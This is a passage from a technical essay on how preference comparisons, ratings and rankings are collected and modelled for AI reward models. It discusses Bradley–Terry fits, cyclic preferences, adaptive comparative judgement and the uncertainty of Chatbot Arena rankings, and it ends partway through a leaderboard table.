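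In most AI datasets, different people judge the three pairs in a triple, so a circular triad may only reflect disagreement between them. Measuring one person's consistency requires having that person judge every pair, which takes 45 judgements for ten responses. Even then, at a 10% error rate, one person's coefficient would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Averaging across 30 similar people would reduce it to about 0.03.

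## How the form of the question changes the ranking

Ranking ten responses takes 45 answers if an annotator compares every pair, ten if she rates each one, and one if she puts them all in order. The shorter methods save work, but they record different information and lead to different mistakes.

### What each kind of answer records

Question formats differ in how many bits an answer can convey. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so an ordered list of them conveys at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. In a best-and-worst choice, the annotator marks only the best and the worst of the four, so there are 12 possible answers, or at most about 3.6 bits. A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each, so the number of bits it can convey depends on its length.

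| Format | Answers for four responses | Most they can convey | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every pair | 6 | 6 bits | Arbitrary choices on close pairs |
| Ordered list | 1 | 4.6 bits | One misreading affects several pairs |
| Best and worst | 1 | 3.6 bits | The middle two stay unordered |
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 4 | 9.3 bits | People use the scale differently |
| Scored rubric | 4 sets of scores | Varies | The criteria miss something important |

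A best-and-worst choice is efficient because it settles five of the six pairs and skips the middle one, which is often hard to judge.

An ordered list implies a result for every pair, but these results are not independent. Six separate comparisons of four responses can turn out in 64 ways. Only 24 of those match an ordered list, and the other 40 contain a cycle. If Maria's real preferences form a cycle, she has to reverse at least one of them to make a list, and the list doesn't show which.

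Mistakes in a list also come in groups. If Maria misreads the best of nine responses and puts it last, she gets eight pairs wrong at once. An analyst who treats the list's 36 pairs as 36 separate votes will therefore get a margin of error that is too small. OpenAI met a related problem in 2022, when its annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time. When the developers mixed pairs from all the lists together, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned the training examples too closely. They therefore kept each list's pairs together in training.

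### Comparisons and rubrics in legal work

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, tested pairwise comparisons against rubrics on 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 answers at each of three quality levels, following prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision and judgement. Fifty-one lawyers alternated between the two methods, comparing three answers in pairs on one task and scoring three answers on the next with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task.

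The lawyers preferred the higher-quality answer in 66.9% of comparisons. It received the higher rubric score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The gap looked much wider when the researchers pooled all the judgements on each task. The average rank correlation with the intended order, on a scale from −1 to 1, was then 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics.

Pooling judgements magnifies small advantages in accuracy. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels. A majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time if each judgement has a 66.9% chance of being right, but only about 64% of the time if that chance is 54.2%.

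Two lawyers rarely saw the same texts, so Yang and colleagues compared each choice with the majority choice of other lawyers who had compared the same quality levels on the same task. The choice matched the majority in 66.2% of cases. About 64% would match if every lawyer independently had a 66.9% chance of picking the better level, so this figure adds little evidence of shared taste beyond the win rate.

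The higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. To separate quality from length, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their pairs again, with the weaker answer replaced by a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

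win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

L is half the drop, or 13.3 percentage points, and Q is 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage above chance, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%. The calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing else that mattered. Even if both assumptions hold, L isn't purely a bias, because a longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis.

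With length balanced, the same model implies a win rate of 57% for the excellent answers, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they cover different pairs and the researchers did not adjust the rubric scores for length. Still, the result weakens the case that lawyers recognise qualities when comparing answers that a rubric can't capture.

These particular rubrics may also have been poor at detecting the differences the prompts created. When Yang and colleagues compared points on each criterion, answers from different quality levels tied about three-quarters of the time. Unlike a vote, though, a rubric shows where an answer lost points.

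The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, and the median rubric score took 4.73. At that pace, comparing every pair among three answers would take about 6 minutes, and scoring all three would take about 14. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of answers, so the two methods take about the same time at six answers. With ten answers, comparing every pair would take about 86 minutes, and scoring all ten would take about 47.

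### Comparisons and ratings of paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. For each of three categories, five specialists judged 50 paintings on five qualities, including composition and brush technique. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5, then, after a two-day break, compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category.

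The average rank correlation between two experts was 0.739 for rankings built from pairs and 0.621 for rankings built from ratings. Differences in how experts used the scale may explain part of the gap. Individual experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%.

The two methods were almost level on Kendall's tau, however, at 0.552 and 0.532. Rating 50 paintings on a five-point scale produces many ties. The two measures treat ties differently, so the size of the advantage depends partly on the measure.

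The comparisons also took far more work. Each painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's comparisons but received only one rating for each quality. Comparisons took 108 of the project's 115 hours, or about seven hours per expert, while ratings took about half an hour per expert. A standard formula estimates the reliability of an average across k people whose individual results correlate at r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

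One expert's comparisons took as much time as ratings from about 15 experts would. With r at 0.621, the average of those 15 experts' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.96 if their errors were independent. The study therefore supports using comparisons when experts are scarce, but a project with plenty of experts and limited hours might do better with ratings.

Ratings also place paintings on a common scale, whereas pairwise scores show only how paintings compare within a set. Fifty masterpieces and fifty clumsy copies could therefore have identical pairwise scores. Zhao and colleagues picked paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, used them as fixed points at levels 2, 3 and 4, and converted the pairwise scores to the five-point scale. Two ways of fitting the scores then differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the fixed points. Some of this closer agreement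 is automatic, because both methods used the same fixed points.

Each expert's comparisons violated transitivity in between 0.10% and 4.47% of triples, so ranking these paintings in a list would have hidden few contradictions.

### Which pairs to compare

A researcher who can't ask about every pair has to choose which to leave out. The researcher can draw each alternative as a dot and each compared pair as a line between two dots. If no line connects one group of dots to the rest, the researcher can't rank an alternative in that group against one outside it, because adding 5 to every Bradley–Terry score in the group wouldn't change the prediction for any pair that people compared.

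A single weak link is only slightly better. Suppose annotators have compared ten poems with one another thousands of times and done the same with ten essays, but the only comparison across the two groups is between one poem and one essay, which were compared 16 times and won eight each. The estimated gap between those two is zero, with a margin of error of about 1 in either direction, so the poem's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. This uncertainty carries over to every comparison between the other poems and essays, and more votes within either group won't reduce it.

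How comparisons are divided among pairs affects the precision of the estimated gaps, even when the network is connected. Suppose a researcher has four closely matched responses and 1,200 comparisons. If she divides the comparisons equally among the six pairs, with 200 each, every estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.10. If she instead uses 400 on each link in a chain from A to B to C to D, the standard error is still about 0.10 between neighbours but rises to 0.17 between A and D, because the errors in the three links add up.

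The Fiedler value, a standard measure of how well connected a network is, summarises this difference. It is zero for a network in separate pieces and small when weak links join large clusters. Here it is 800 for the six pairs and about 234 for the chain. Pukdee and colleagues define a broader measure of connectivity that also applies to reward models. This measure is equivalent to the Fiedler value when each alternative has its own score. They prove an upper limit on the average squared error in the score gaps, and the limit halves when connectivity doubles.

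Accuracy also depends on the margin, the true gap between two scores. An estimate orders two alternatives correctly when its error is smaller than the margin. In simulations with 16 alternatives, Pukdee and colleagues spaced the scores evenly without changing their order, which improved accuracy most when comparisons were scarce. Improving connectivity helped only when the margins were large, so a better choice of pairs can't do much to separate two responses that are almost equally good.

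They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, including UltraFeedback, and tested all the models on UltraFeedback responses. Connectivity here measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
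| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but did better than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on safety and had much lower connectivity. This fits the theory, but four datasets are a small sample, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it was tested on material similar to its own. PKU-SafeRLHF also did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having smaller margins and lower connectivity.

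### How many comparisons are enough

Education researchers have the most experience with this question, because they use pairwise comparisons to mark essays and other work that is hard to score. They call the method comparative judgement, and usually report a statistic called scale separation reliability:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

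If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 0.8, the reliability is (4 − 0.8) / 4, or 0.8. By this estimate, 80% of the variation comes from real differences between the essays and 20% from error.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons and recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are items, which usually gives a reliability of at least 0.8. For 100 essays, this means 1,000 comparisons out of a possible 4,950. Each comparison involves two items, so each item appears about 20 times. San Verhavert and colleagues had earlier analysed 49 education studies and suggested 10 to 14 appearances per item for a reliability of 0.7 and 26 to 37 for 0.9.

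A more direct check is to split the judges into two random groups, calculate scores from each group's answers, and correlate the two sets of scores. Kinnear and colleagues did this for the 64 datasets they knew were collected without adaptive pair selection. In 32 of the 35 cases where the reliability statistic for one group was above 0.8, the correlation between the groups was above 0.7.

Reliability can stay low after many comparisons if people disagree. When members of the public compared coffees, ice creams and pizzas, the reliability statistic stayed below 0.8 even though each item appeared in more than 100 comparisons. Kinnear and colleagues suggest that differences in taste may explain this. However, *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2021) warns that the statistic can overestimate reliability when judges apply different standards.

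### Why adaptive pairing can look too reliable

A comparison between two evenly matched essays is more informative than one with an obvious winner. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information about the gap between two essays is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first essay wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one essay wins 90% of the time. Adaptive systems therefore pair essays whose scores so far are similar, but those early scores depend partly on luck.

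Suppose 100 essays are equally good and the judges toss a coin for every choice. A random first round produces 50 winners and 50 losers. If the system then compares winners only with winners and losers only with losers, the only comparisons between the two groups are from the first round, which the winners won 50 to 0. A larger gap between the groups always fits that record better, so the estimated gap grows until the software stops it. Random pairing would keep matching first-round winners with first-round losers. The winners would lose about half of these later contests, and the estimated gap would shrink.

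Real systems mix the groups more, but lucky essays are still compared with too few of the essays that would lower their scores, so the variance of the scores stays too high. Each new comparison also reduces the standard errors, which the software calculates as if luck had not affected which pairs were chosen. Both effects raise the reliability statistic.

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations in which random data produced reliability values above 0.8. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) tested the method on real English essays. The adaptive session had a reported reliability of 0.97, but comparing every pair in a subset of the essays gave 0.82. A non-adaptive session had a reliability of only 0.70, yet its results correlated slightly better with the examiner's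 marks than the adaptive session's did.

Adaptive pairing can still save work, and *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) argues that the problem lies in measuring its reliability. One company, Digital Assess, made its system less adaptive because of these concerns, and another, No More Marking, stopped investigating an adaptive system of its own. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes how the developers of the original algorithm modified it in response to Bramley's criticism. Researchers can check an adaptive ranking by running a second session from scratch with different judges. If the judges answered by coin toss, the two rankings would be unrelated, even if each session had a high reliability statistic.

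### When a near-duplicate changes the result

Choosing the best of several alternatives creates another problem when some are nearly identical. The Plackett–Luce model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the ratio between the chances of choosing A and B does not depend on what else is available. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with guesses at someone's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" each get 50% of the choices. Adding "feline" should only split the choices that went to "cat", leaving "dog" with 50% and giving "cat" and "feline" 25% each. But the model requires "dog" and "cat" to remain equal, so if "cat" and "feline" are also equal, each of the three must get a third.

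Adding a similar response to the options can reverse a ranking. Suppose 60% of people prefer detailed responses and 40% prefer short ones. If everyone chooses between one detailed response and one short one, the detailed response's fitted score is 0.41 higher. If everyone instead chooses from two detailed responses and one short one, the detailed responses get 30% each and the short one gets 40%. The short response's fitted score is then higher than that of either detailed response by the natural logarithm of 4/3, or 0.29, even though most people prefer detail.

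Xu and colleagues produced this reversal in a reward model, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the choices in the test. When each training example instead offered one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%. The three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, so each got about 23%, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment used only one question and no human annotators, but the arithmetic would be the same if people divided their votes this way.

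The threshold depends on how common each kind of response is. Suppose 80% of the responses in Xu and colleagues' simplified model are of the more popular kind. Training then favours that kind only if more than 60% of people prefer it when they choose from sets of three, or more than 66% with sets of four. As the sets grow, the threshold approaches 80%.

Asking for full lists helps in the example with two detailed responses and one short one. If people order the two detailed responses at random, the best-fitting Plackett–Luce scores correctly put both ahead of the short one, but predict that a detailed response would beat it 67% of the time instead of the true 60%. Splitting the lists into pairs and fitting Bradley–Terry gives exactly 60%.

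Pairwise comparisons can have a related problem when annotators disagree. In the earlier example of five annotators, A got the highest Bradley–Terry score even though C beat it by three votes to two. C would have come first if B had not been included, but every annotator ranked B directly below A, as they might rank a slightly worse copy of A, and this gave A a unanimous win over B.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) demonstrates this kind of reversal in simulated training. With two alternatives, the trained policy almost always chose the one the majority preferred, but adding a third made it switch almost entirely to the other of the original two. The paper's proposed method, a maximal lottery, chooses at random, with the odds set so that no alternative would beat its choice more than half the time on average. It gave nearly all the probability to the majority's preferred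 alternative in both cases.

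## What a single score keeps and loses

The Bradley–Terry model returns scores even when they fit the votes badly, so it helps to know when an exact fit is possible and what information the scores lose when it isn't.

### The condition for an exact fit

Scores can fit a set of win rates exactly if, and only if, the log odds (the natural logarithms of the odds of winning) add up to zero around every loop of compared alternatives. With scores a, b and c, the log odds are the gaps between the scores, which cancel:

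(a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0

In the earlier example, A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, so both log odds are 1. If A beats C 88% of the time, as Bradley–Terry requires, C's log odds against A are −2 and the loop adds up to zero. If A beats C only 73% of the time, the loop adds up to 1 and no three scores can fit all three percentages, even though the majority in every pair agrees with the order A-B-C.

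Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that the condition is also sufficient when comparisons link all the alternatives. Xing gives one alternative a score of zero and scores each of the others by adding up the log odds along a chain of comparisons from it to the first. Two chains could give the same alternative different scores only if together they formed a loop whose log odds didn't add up to zero, which the condition rules out.

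Exchange rates work the same way, as Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. If changing euros into dollars, dollars into pounds and pounds back into euros always returns the original amount, each currency has a single consistent value. Otherwise, a trader can profit by going round the loop in one direction. Consistent rates multiply to one around the loop, so their logarithms add up to zero.

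Checking loops of three is enough when people have compared every pair. If they have compared only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, there are no loops of three to check, but the loop of four can still be inconsistent.

### Separating the scores from the cycles

Real win rates almost never meet the condition exactly, so it is more useful to measure how far they are from meeting it. Jiang and colleagues do this with the Hodge decomposition, a tool from geometry that splits the log odds into a part that scores can express and a cyclic remainder. They use least squares to find the scores whose gaps are closest to the observed log odds, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. The remainder is the difference between the observed log odds and those gaps.

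Xing gives an example in which discarding the remainder changes the winner. Three responses have these log odds, where ε is a small positive number:

- A over B: ε
- A over C: ε
- B over C: 5ε

Every majority supports the order A-B-C. If each pair has the same number of comparisons, the least-squares score of a response is its average log odds against all three responses, counting its log odds against itself as zero. The scores are (ε + ε) / 3 for A, (−ε + 5ε) / 3 for B and (−ε − 5ε) / 3 for C. Adding 2ε to each score sets C to zero, A to 8ε/3 and B to 10ε/3, so B ranks first even though a majority prefers A to B.

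| Pair | Observed log odds | Gap between scores | Cyclic remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | ε | −2ε/3 | 5ε/3 |
| B over C | 5ε | 10ε/3 | 5ε/3 |
| C over A | −ε | −8ε/3 | 5ε/3 |

The remainder runs from A to B to C and back to A with equal strength at each step, although the majorities contain no cycle. The sum of the squared log odds equals the sum of squares for the part the scores fit plus the sum of squares for the remainder. The remainder's share of that total, about 31% here, measures how much the scores leave out.

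The Bradley–Terry fit is almost identical to the least-squares fit when win rates are close to 50%, and Xing reports that the reversal persists at larger gaps. When ε is 0.4, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. But the fitted scores predict that B would beat A 53% of the time. B ranks first because its frequent wins over C raise its average win rate to 64%, compared with A's 60%.

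The winner also depends on how often people compare each pair. When ε is small, A comes first only if people compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. A site could therefore change the order by showing some pairs more often, even if nobody's preferences changed.

Jiang and colleagues propose publishing the size of the remainder with every ranking as a "certificate of reliability". They also split the remainder into a local part, which comes from loops of three items, and a global part, which comes from longer loops around gaps in the data. They suggest that if most of the remainder is local, the broad order is probably sound even if the order of closely ranked items isn't. For example, diners' combined preferences might form one loop among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, even though nearly all diners prefer the second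 group to the first.

This is only a rule of thumb, because when people have compared every pair, the whole remainder is local by definition, even if they prefer the last-ranked food to the first. To test the broad order, an analyst would have to check which pairs account for the remainder.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

Xing's explanation for such remainders is that annotators notice some differences more easily than others. The model is

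log odds = default + attention × true difference

The true difference is how much better one response would seem to an annotator who had taken in everything relevant. Attention is how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default covers habits such as favouring the response on the left.

In the example, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and there is no default. Attention is ε between A and B, ε/2 between A and C, and 5ε between B and C. This might happen if B and C share a layout that makes C's mistake easy to spot when the two are compared, while A's different layout makes that mistake easy to miss when C is compared with A. Equal attention on every pair would only stretch or shrink the scale, and the scores would keep the right order.

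An almost even vote can therefore mean that the responses differ little in quality, or that voters often miss a larger difference, as when a fluent answer contains a serious but subtle error. A true difference of 0.1 with attention of 1 gives log odds of 0.1, and so does a true difference of 2 with attention of 0.05. Both produce a win rate of 52.5%, and even a million votes could not distinguish them, because the win rate depends only on the product of true difference and attention. Bradley–Terry treats both as a small gap in quality.

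Defaults make the problem worse. Xing proves that for any proposed set of values, even the exact reverse of the true ones, some set of defaults would reproduce every win rate. More votes or a larger reward model can't rule these alternatives out without further assumptions about attention or defaults.

If there is no default, more votes can still show which response is better, but many may be needed. When the log odds are 0.1, any method needs at least 324 votes to keep the chance of picking the wrong response below 5%. Halving attention raises this minimum to about 1,300, because it grows with the inverse square of attention.

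A perfect fit also doesn't show that the scores measure what the researcher wants. If annotators give every response a bonus for sounding confident, the bonus becomes part of its score. Every loop still adds up to zero, so the cyclic remainder doesn't reveal the bonus.

Xing suggests recording response times as well as choices. In an existing experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements of which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times give information about the size of a difference that a single choice doesn't. But all the differences in that experiment were visible. A hidden difference might slow annotators down just as a small one does, and then response times wouldn't distinguish the two either.

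### How much is lost on Chatbot Arena

Xing tested for a cyclic remainder in 57,477 public votes from Chatbot Arena. Xing excluded ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The cyclic remainder accounted for 4.2% of the squared log odds.

Chance alone produces some cyclic share, so Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores and simulated new votes from them 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and rarely reached the observed 4.2% (p = 0.008). One score per model therefore does not fully describe these votes.

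The scores lost little information, only 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after allowing for noise. A fair coin toss, for scale, carries one bit. For an evenly matched pair, a loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to misjudging the win rate by about 2 percentage points. That error is still close to the leader's 2.6-point advantage over twelfth place in September 2026. The effect on the ranking should be smaller, because a model's score averages over many opponents.

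The result also depends on how ties are counted. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides, as Arena does, weakens the evidence to p = 0.06 on the same pairs, and adding pairs with fewer comparisons makes the result insignificant.

Attention is only one possible cause. Xing found the largest excess on coding prompts, where the cyclic share was 8.1% against the 4.5% expected from noise, and suggests that code may be especially hard to evaluate. But the coding result was not significant by itself (p = 0.088), and Xing found no excess on mathematical prompts, which should also be hard to evaluate.

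Pooling votes from different prompts or people can produce the same pattern, as Xing acknowledges. Suppose models A, B and C have scores of 4, 2 and 0 on coding prompts but are equally good at small talk, and half the votes come from each kind of prompt. In the pooled votes, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% and A beats C 74%. Scores that matched the first two rates would predict 83% for the third. The pooled votes therefore have a cyclic remainder, even though a single score per model fits each kind of prompt perfectly and nobody overlooked anything.

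### Models that can represent cycles

A reward model can keep the cyclic part if it gives each response more than one number. In the general preference model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, each response is a point with two coordinates, x and y, or several such pairs of coordinates. With one pair, the log odds that A beats B are

x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)

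Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the formula's result, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two win rates add up to 100%. If every response has y = 1, the formula reduces to x(A) − x(B), which is Bradley–Terry. If three responses are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next about 70% of the time, which makes a perfect cycle. With enough pairs of coordinates, the model can represent any set of win rates.

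Developers could already represent cycles with a model that takes two responses together and predicts the winner. Comparing every pair among ten responses this way requires running the model 45 times, and its prediction can change with the order of the two responses. The general preference model processes each response only once, and the order of the responses doesn't affect its predictions.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the model on cycles they built from ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It predicted 100% of the choices, while Bradley–Terry predicted 50% to 63%. A ranking can get at most two of the three choices in a cycle right, or about 67%, so 63% is close to the best that single scores could do. The test shows that the model can learn cycles, but not how often they occur in people's actual preferences, because the researchers constructed them.

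On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model, Gemma 2B, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with Llama 3.1 8B. Each RewardBench item is a separate pair of responses with one marked as better, so a model that gives each response a single score could also rank every pair correctly. The gains may come from the extra flexibility in training rather than from cycles in people's preferences.

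The researchers then used both kinds of preference model to train a chatbot, with two training methods called SPPO and GPO. A GPT-4 model judged the chatbot's answers against those of a reference model. After three rounds, the results were as follows, with Bradley–Terry first in each cell and the general model second:

| Preference model and method | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Change in answer length |
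| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1%, 45.6% | 40.0%, 36.1% | +17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2%, 48.3% | 42.2%, 37.7% | +20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9%, 41.6% | 42.6%, 39.5% | +22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6%, 41.5% | 40.4%, 39.0% | +65% |

The general model had a higher win rate than Bradley–Terry in all four cases, but its answers were longer. Once the benchmark adjusted for length, Bradley–Terry did better in all four. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the unadjusted win rates.

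*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the general model cannot always represent a clear winner above a cycle. With two coordinates, a response beats exactly those that lie within half a turn of it in one direction around the centre. Three responses in a cycle surround the centre, so no half turn contains all of them, and the model cannot represent a fourth response that beats all three, like the Condorcet winner D in the earlier example. More coordinates help, but for any fixed number of coordinates, some cycles are still too complex.

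Their solution is to add the two parts together:

log odds = gap between scores + cyclic term

A clear winner can then have a high score. On RewardBench 2, which tests picking the best of four responses, this hybrid averaged 57.6% with Gemma 2B, compared with 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the general model. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 70.95%, compared with 70.10% for Bradley–Terry and 70.08% for the general model.

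These gains are too small to support strong conclusions. Huang and colleagues highlight the hybrid's results on questions with several equally good answers, but with Llama it scored 74.5% against 73.5% on these, a difference of one correct answer out of 102. In one Llama version, removing a constraint they consider important raised the average to 71.25%, above the main result.

The ordinary ranking and the cyclic term are also less separate in practice than in theory. The method assumes that the coordinates in the cyclic term average zero, but in one trained model they averaged 0.13 and −0.51. The researchers acknowledge that the cyclic term may have absorbed some of the ordinary ranking, so developers can't use its size to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

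### Keeping only well-supported cycles

Noise alone would account for more than half of the cyclic share in the Arena votes, so a model that reproduced the entire share would mostly be reproducing noise.

Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, also separate scores from cycles, but they reduce this risk by assuming that most of the cyclic part is close to zero and pulling it towards zero unless the data strongly support it. Their model can also include known features of each pairing, which may explain some of the cycles.

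The model gives the probability that a coherent ranking exists, meaning that the win rates satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. When the evidence for a full order is weak, the model can instead produce a ranking of blocks, which leaves the members of each block unordered, or a diagram showing only the pairs whose winner is reasonably certain. Both limit the expected share of wrong claims to a level the analyst chooses.

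A leaderboard could use either, but Okahara and colleagues tested the model only on simulations and on dominance contests between animals. Leaderboards also compare few of the possible pairs. With 32 models there are 31 independent score gaps and 465 independent cyclic quantities, but the Arena test had enough votes on only 74 pairs, so the starting assumption would determine most of the cyclic part.

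### What to choose when nothing beats everything

If every response loses to some other response, there is no obvious best one to train a chatbot towards. Both Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues treat the choice as a game in which two players each pick a response and the preferred one wins. They aim for a Nash equilibrium, which here is the maximal lottery described earlier, a mixture of responses that no single response beats more than half the time on average.

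Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 80% of the time. The equilibrium mixture is 20% A, 60% B and 20% C. Against this mixture, C wins 80% of its contests with A, 40% with B and 50% with C, for a weighted average of 50%. A and B also average 50%.

Bradley–Terry would rank C first, because its average win rate against the other two is 60%, compared with 50% for B and 40% for A. But a chatbot that always gave C would lose to one that always gave B. The mixture avoids this, but its answer to the same question varies from one time to the next.

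Neither team has shown that its chatbot reaches such an equilibrium. Their proofs are about the average of the chatbots from all training rounds as the number of rounds grows, but their experiments tested individual chatbots after one to three rounds.

In Huang and colleagues' main setting, the first round of training uses only the scores, and later rounds gradually add the cyclic term. With preference models based on Gemma 2B, the resulting chatbot won 46.8% of its contests on the benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9% for one trained with Bradley–Terry and SPPO. Since the training schedule changed along with the preference model, this comparison doesn't show how much the cyclic term contributed.

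### Keeping one score and repairing the data

The strongest results for a single score come from better data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry method on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. Their main 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

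The same Skywork model scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2. The Bradley–Terry model that Huang and colleagues trained from the same base, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 70.1%, and adding a cyclic term raised that by less than one point. The Skywork model had over 300 times as much training data, but quantity alone does not explain its lead. In an earlier experiment, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs produced almost no improvement, while about 290,000 selected pairs were enough to beat the previous best model.

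Liu and colleagues treat most cycles as labelling problems to repair. Language models first mark how objective and controversial each comparison is, since conflicts are more common on subjective questions. The team then looks for pairs similar to those the current reward model gets wrong and has language models relabel them, guided by examples that people have checked.

For the largest batch, they used a "gold" reward model trained only on labels that people had verified. They kept a pair if its label agreed with the gold model and with either another reward model or the language model judges. They also reversed the labels of many discarded pairs and used those pairs to train an experimental version, which averaged 88.6%.

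People who checked samples agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of its reversals. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. Many of the conflicting labels therefore seem to have been mistakes, as we might expect when language models wrote most of the dataset's text.

But the filter would also remove genuine cycles. The gold model gives each response one score, so pairs that agree with it can never form a cycle. A good fit to the repaired data therefore doesn't show that the original preferences were transitive. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward model may not capture conflicting tastes, and that their detailed labelling guidelines may leave out minority preferences. The benchmarks are unlikely to reveal this loss, because most of their pairs have a clear right answer.

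The project also suggests that giving annotators guidelines and tools can help with hidden differences. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's average by 0.4 points. When they also had guidelines, and search engines and language models to help check facts and run code, the gain was 3.2 points. The annotators labelled different sets of pairs under each condition, but models trained on the original labels of those sets differed by no more than 0.6 points.

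## How easily a published ranking changes

A leaderboard's order is based on one set of votes. Using votes from a different month, filtering them more strictly or deleting a handful could change the order, and the published margins of error account for only some of these changes.

### From margins of error to ranges of ranks

The bootstrap estimates how much a ranking would vary if researchers could collect the votes again. It treats the existing votes as a stand-in for all the votes that people might have cast. For a dataset of 57,477 votes, it has four steps:

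1. Draw a vote at random, record it and put it back, until there are 57,477 recorded votes. Some votes appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Fit Bradley–Terry scores to the recorded votes and rank the models.
3. Repeat the first two steps, perhaps 1,000 times.
4. For each model, discard the highest 2.5% and the lowest 2.5% of its scores. The remaining scores span a 95% interval. Doing the same with its ranks gives a range of ranks.

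Suppose a model comes first in 600 of the 1,000 rankings, second in 300 and third in 100. Its range is first to third. A table that listed it only as "first" would not show that another model came first in 40% of the rankings.

An analyst can also work out a range of ranks from the score intervals. Since November 2025, Arena has listed a "rank spread" beside each model's place:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval

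worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval

These rows come from Arena's text leaderboard in autumn 2026:

| Place | Developer | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
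| 23 | OpenAI | 1485 ± 4 | 43,925 | 13–34 |
| 24 | Moonshot | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |

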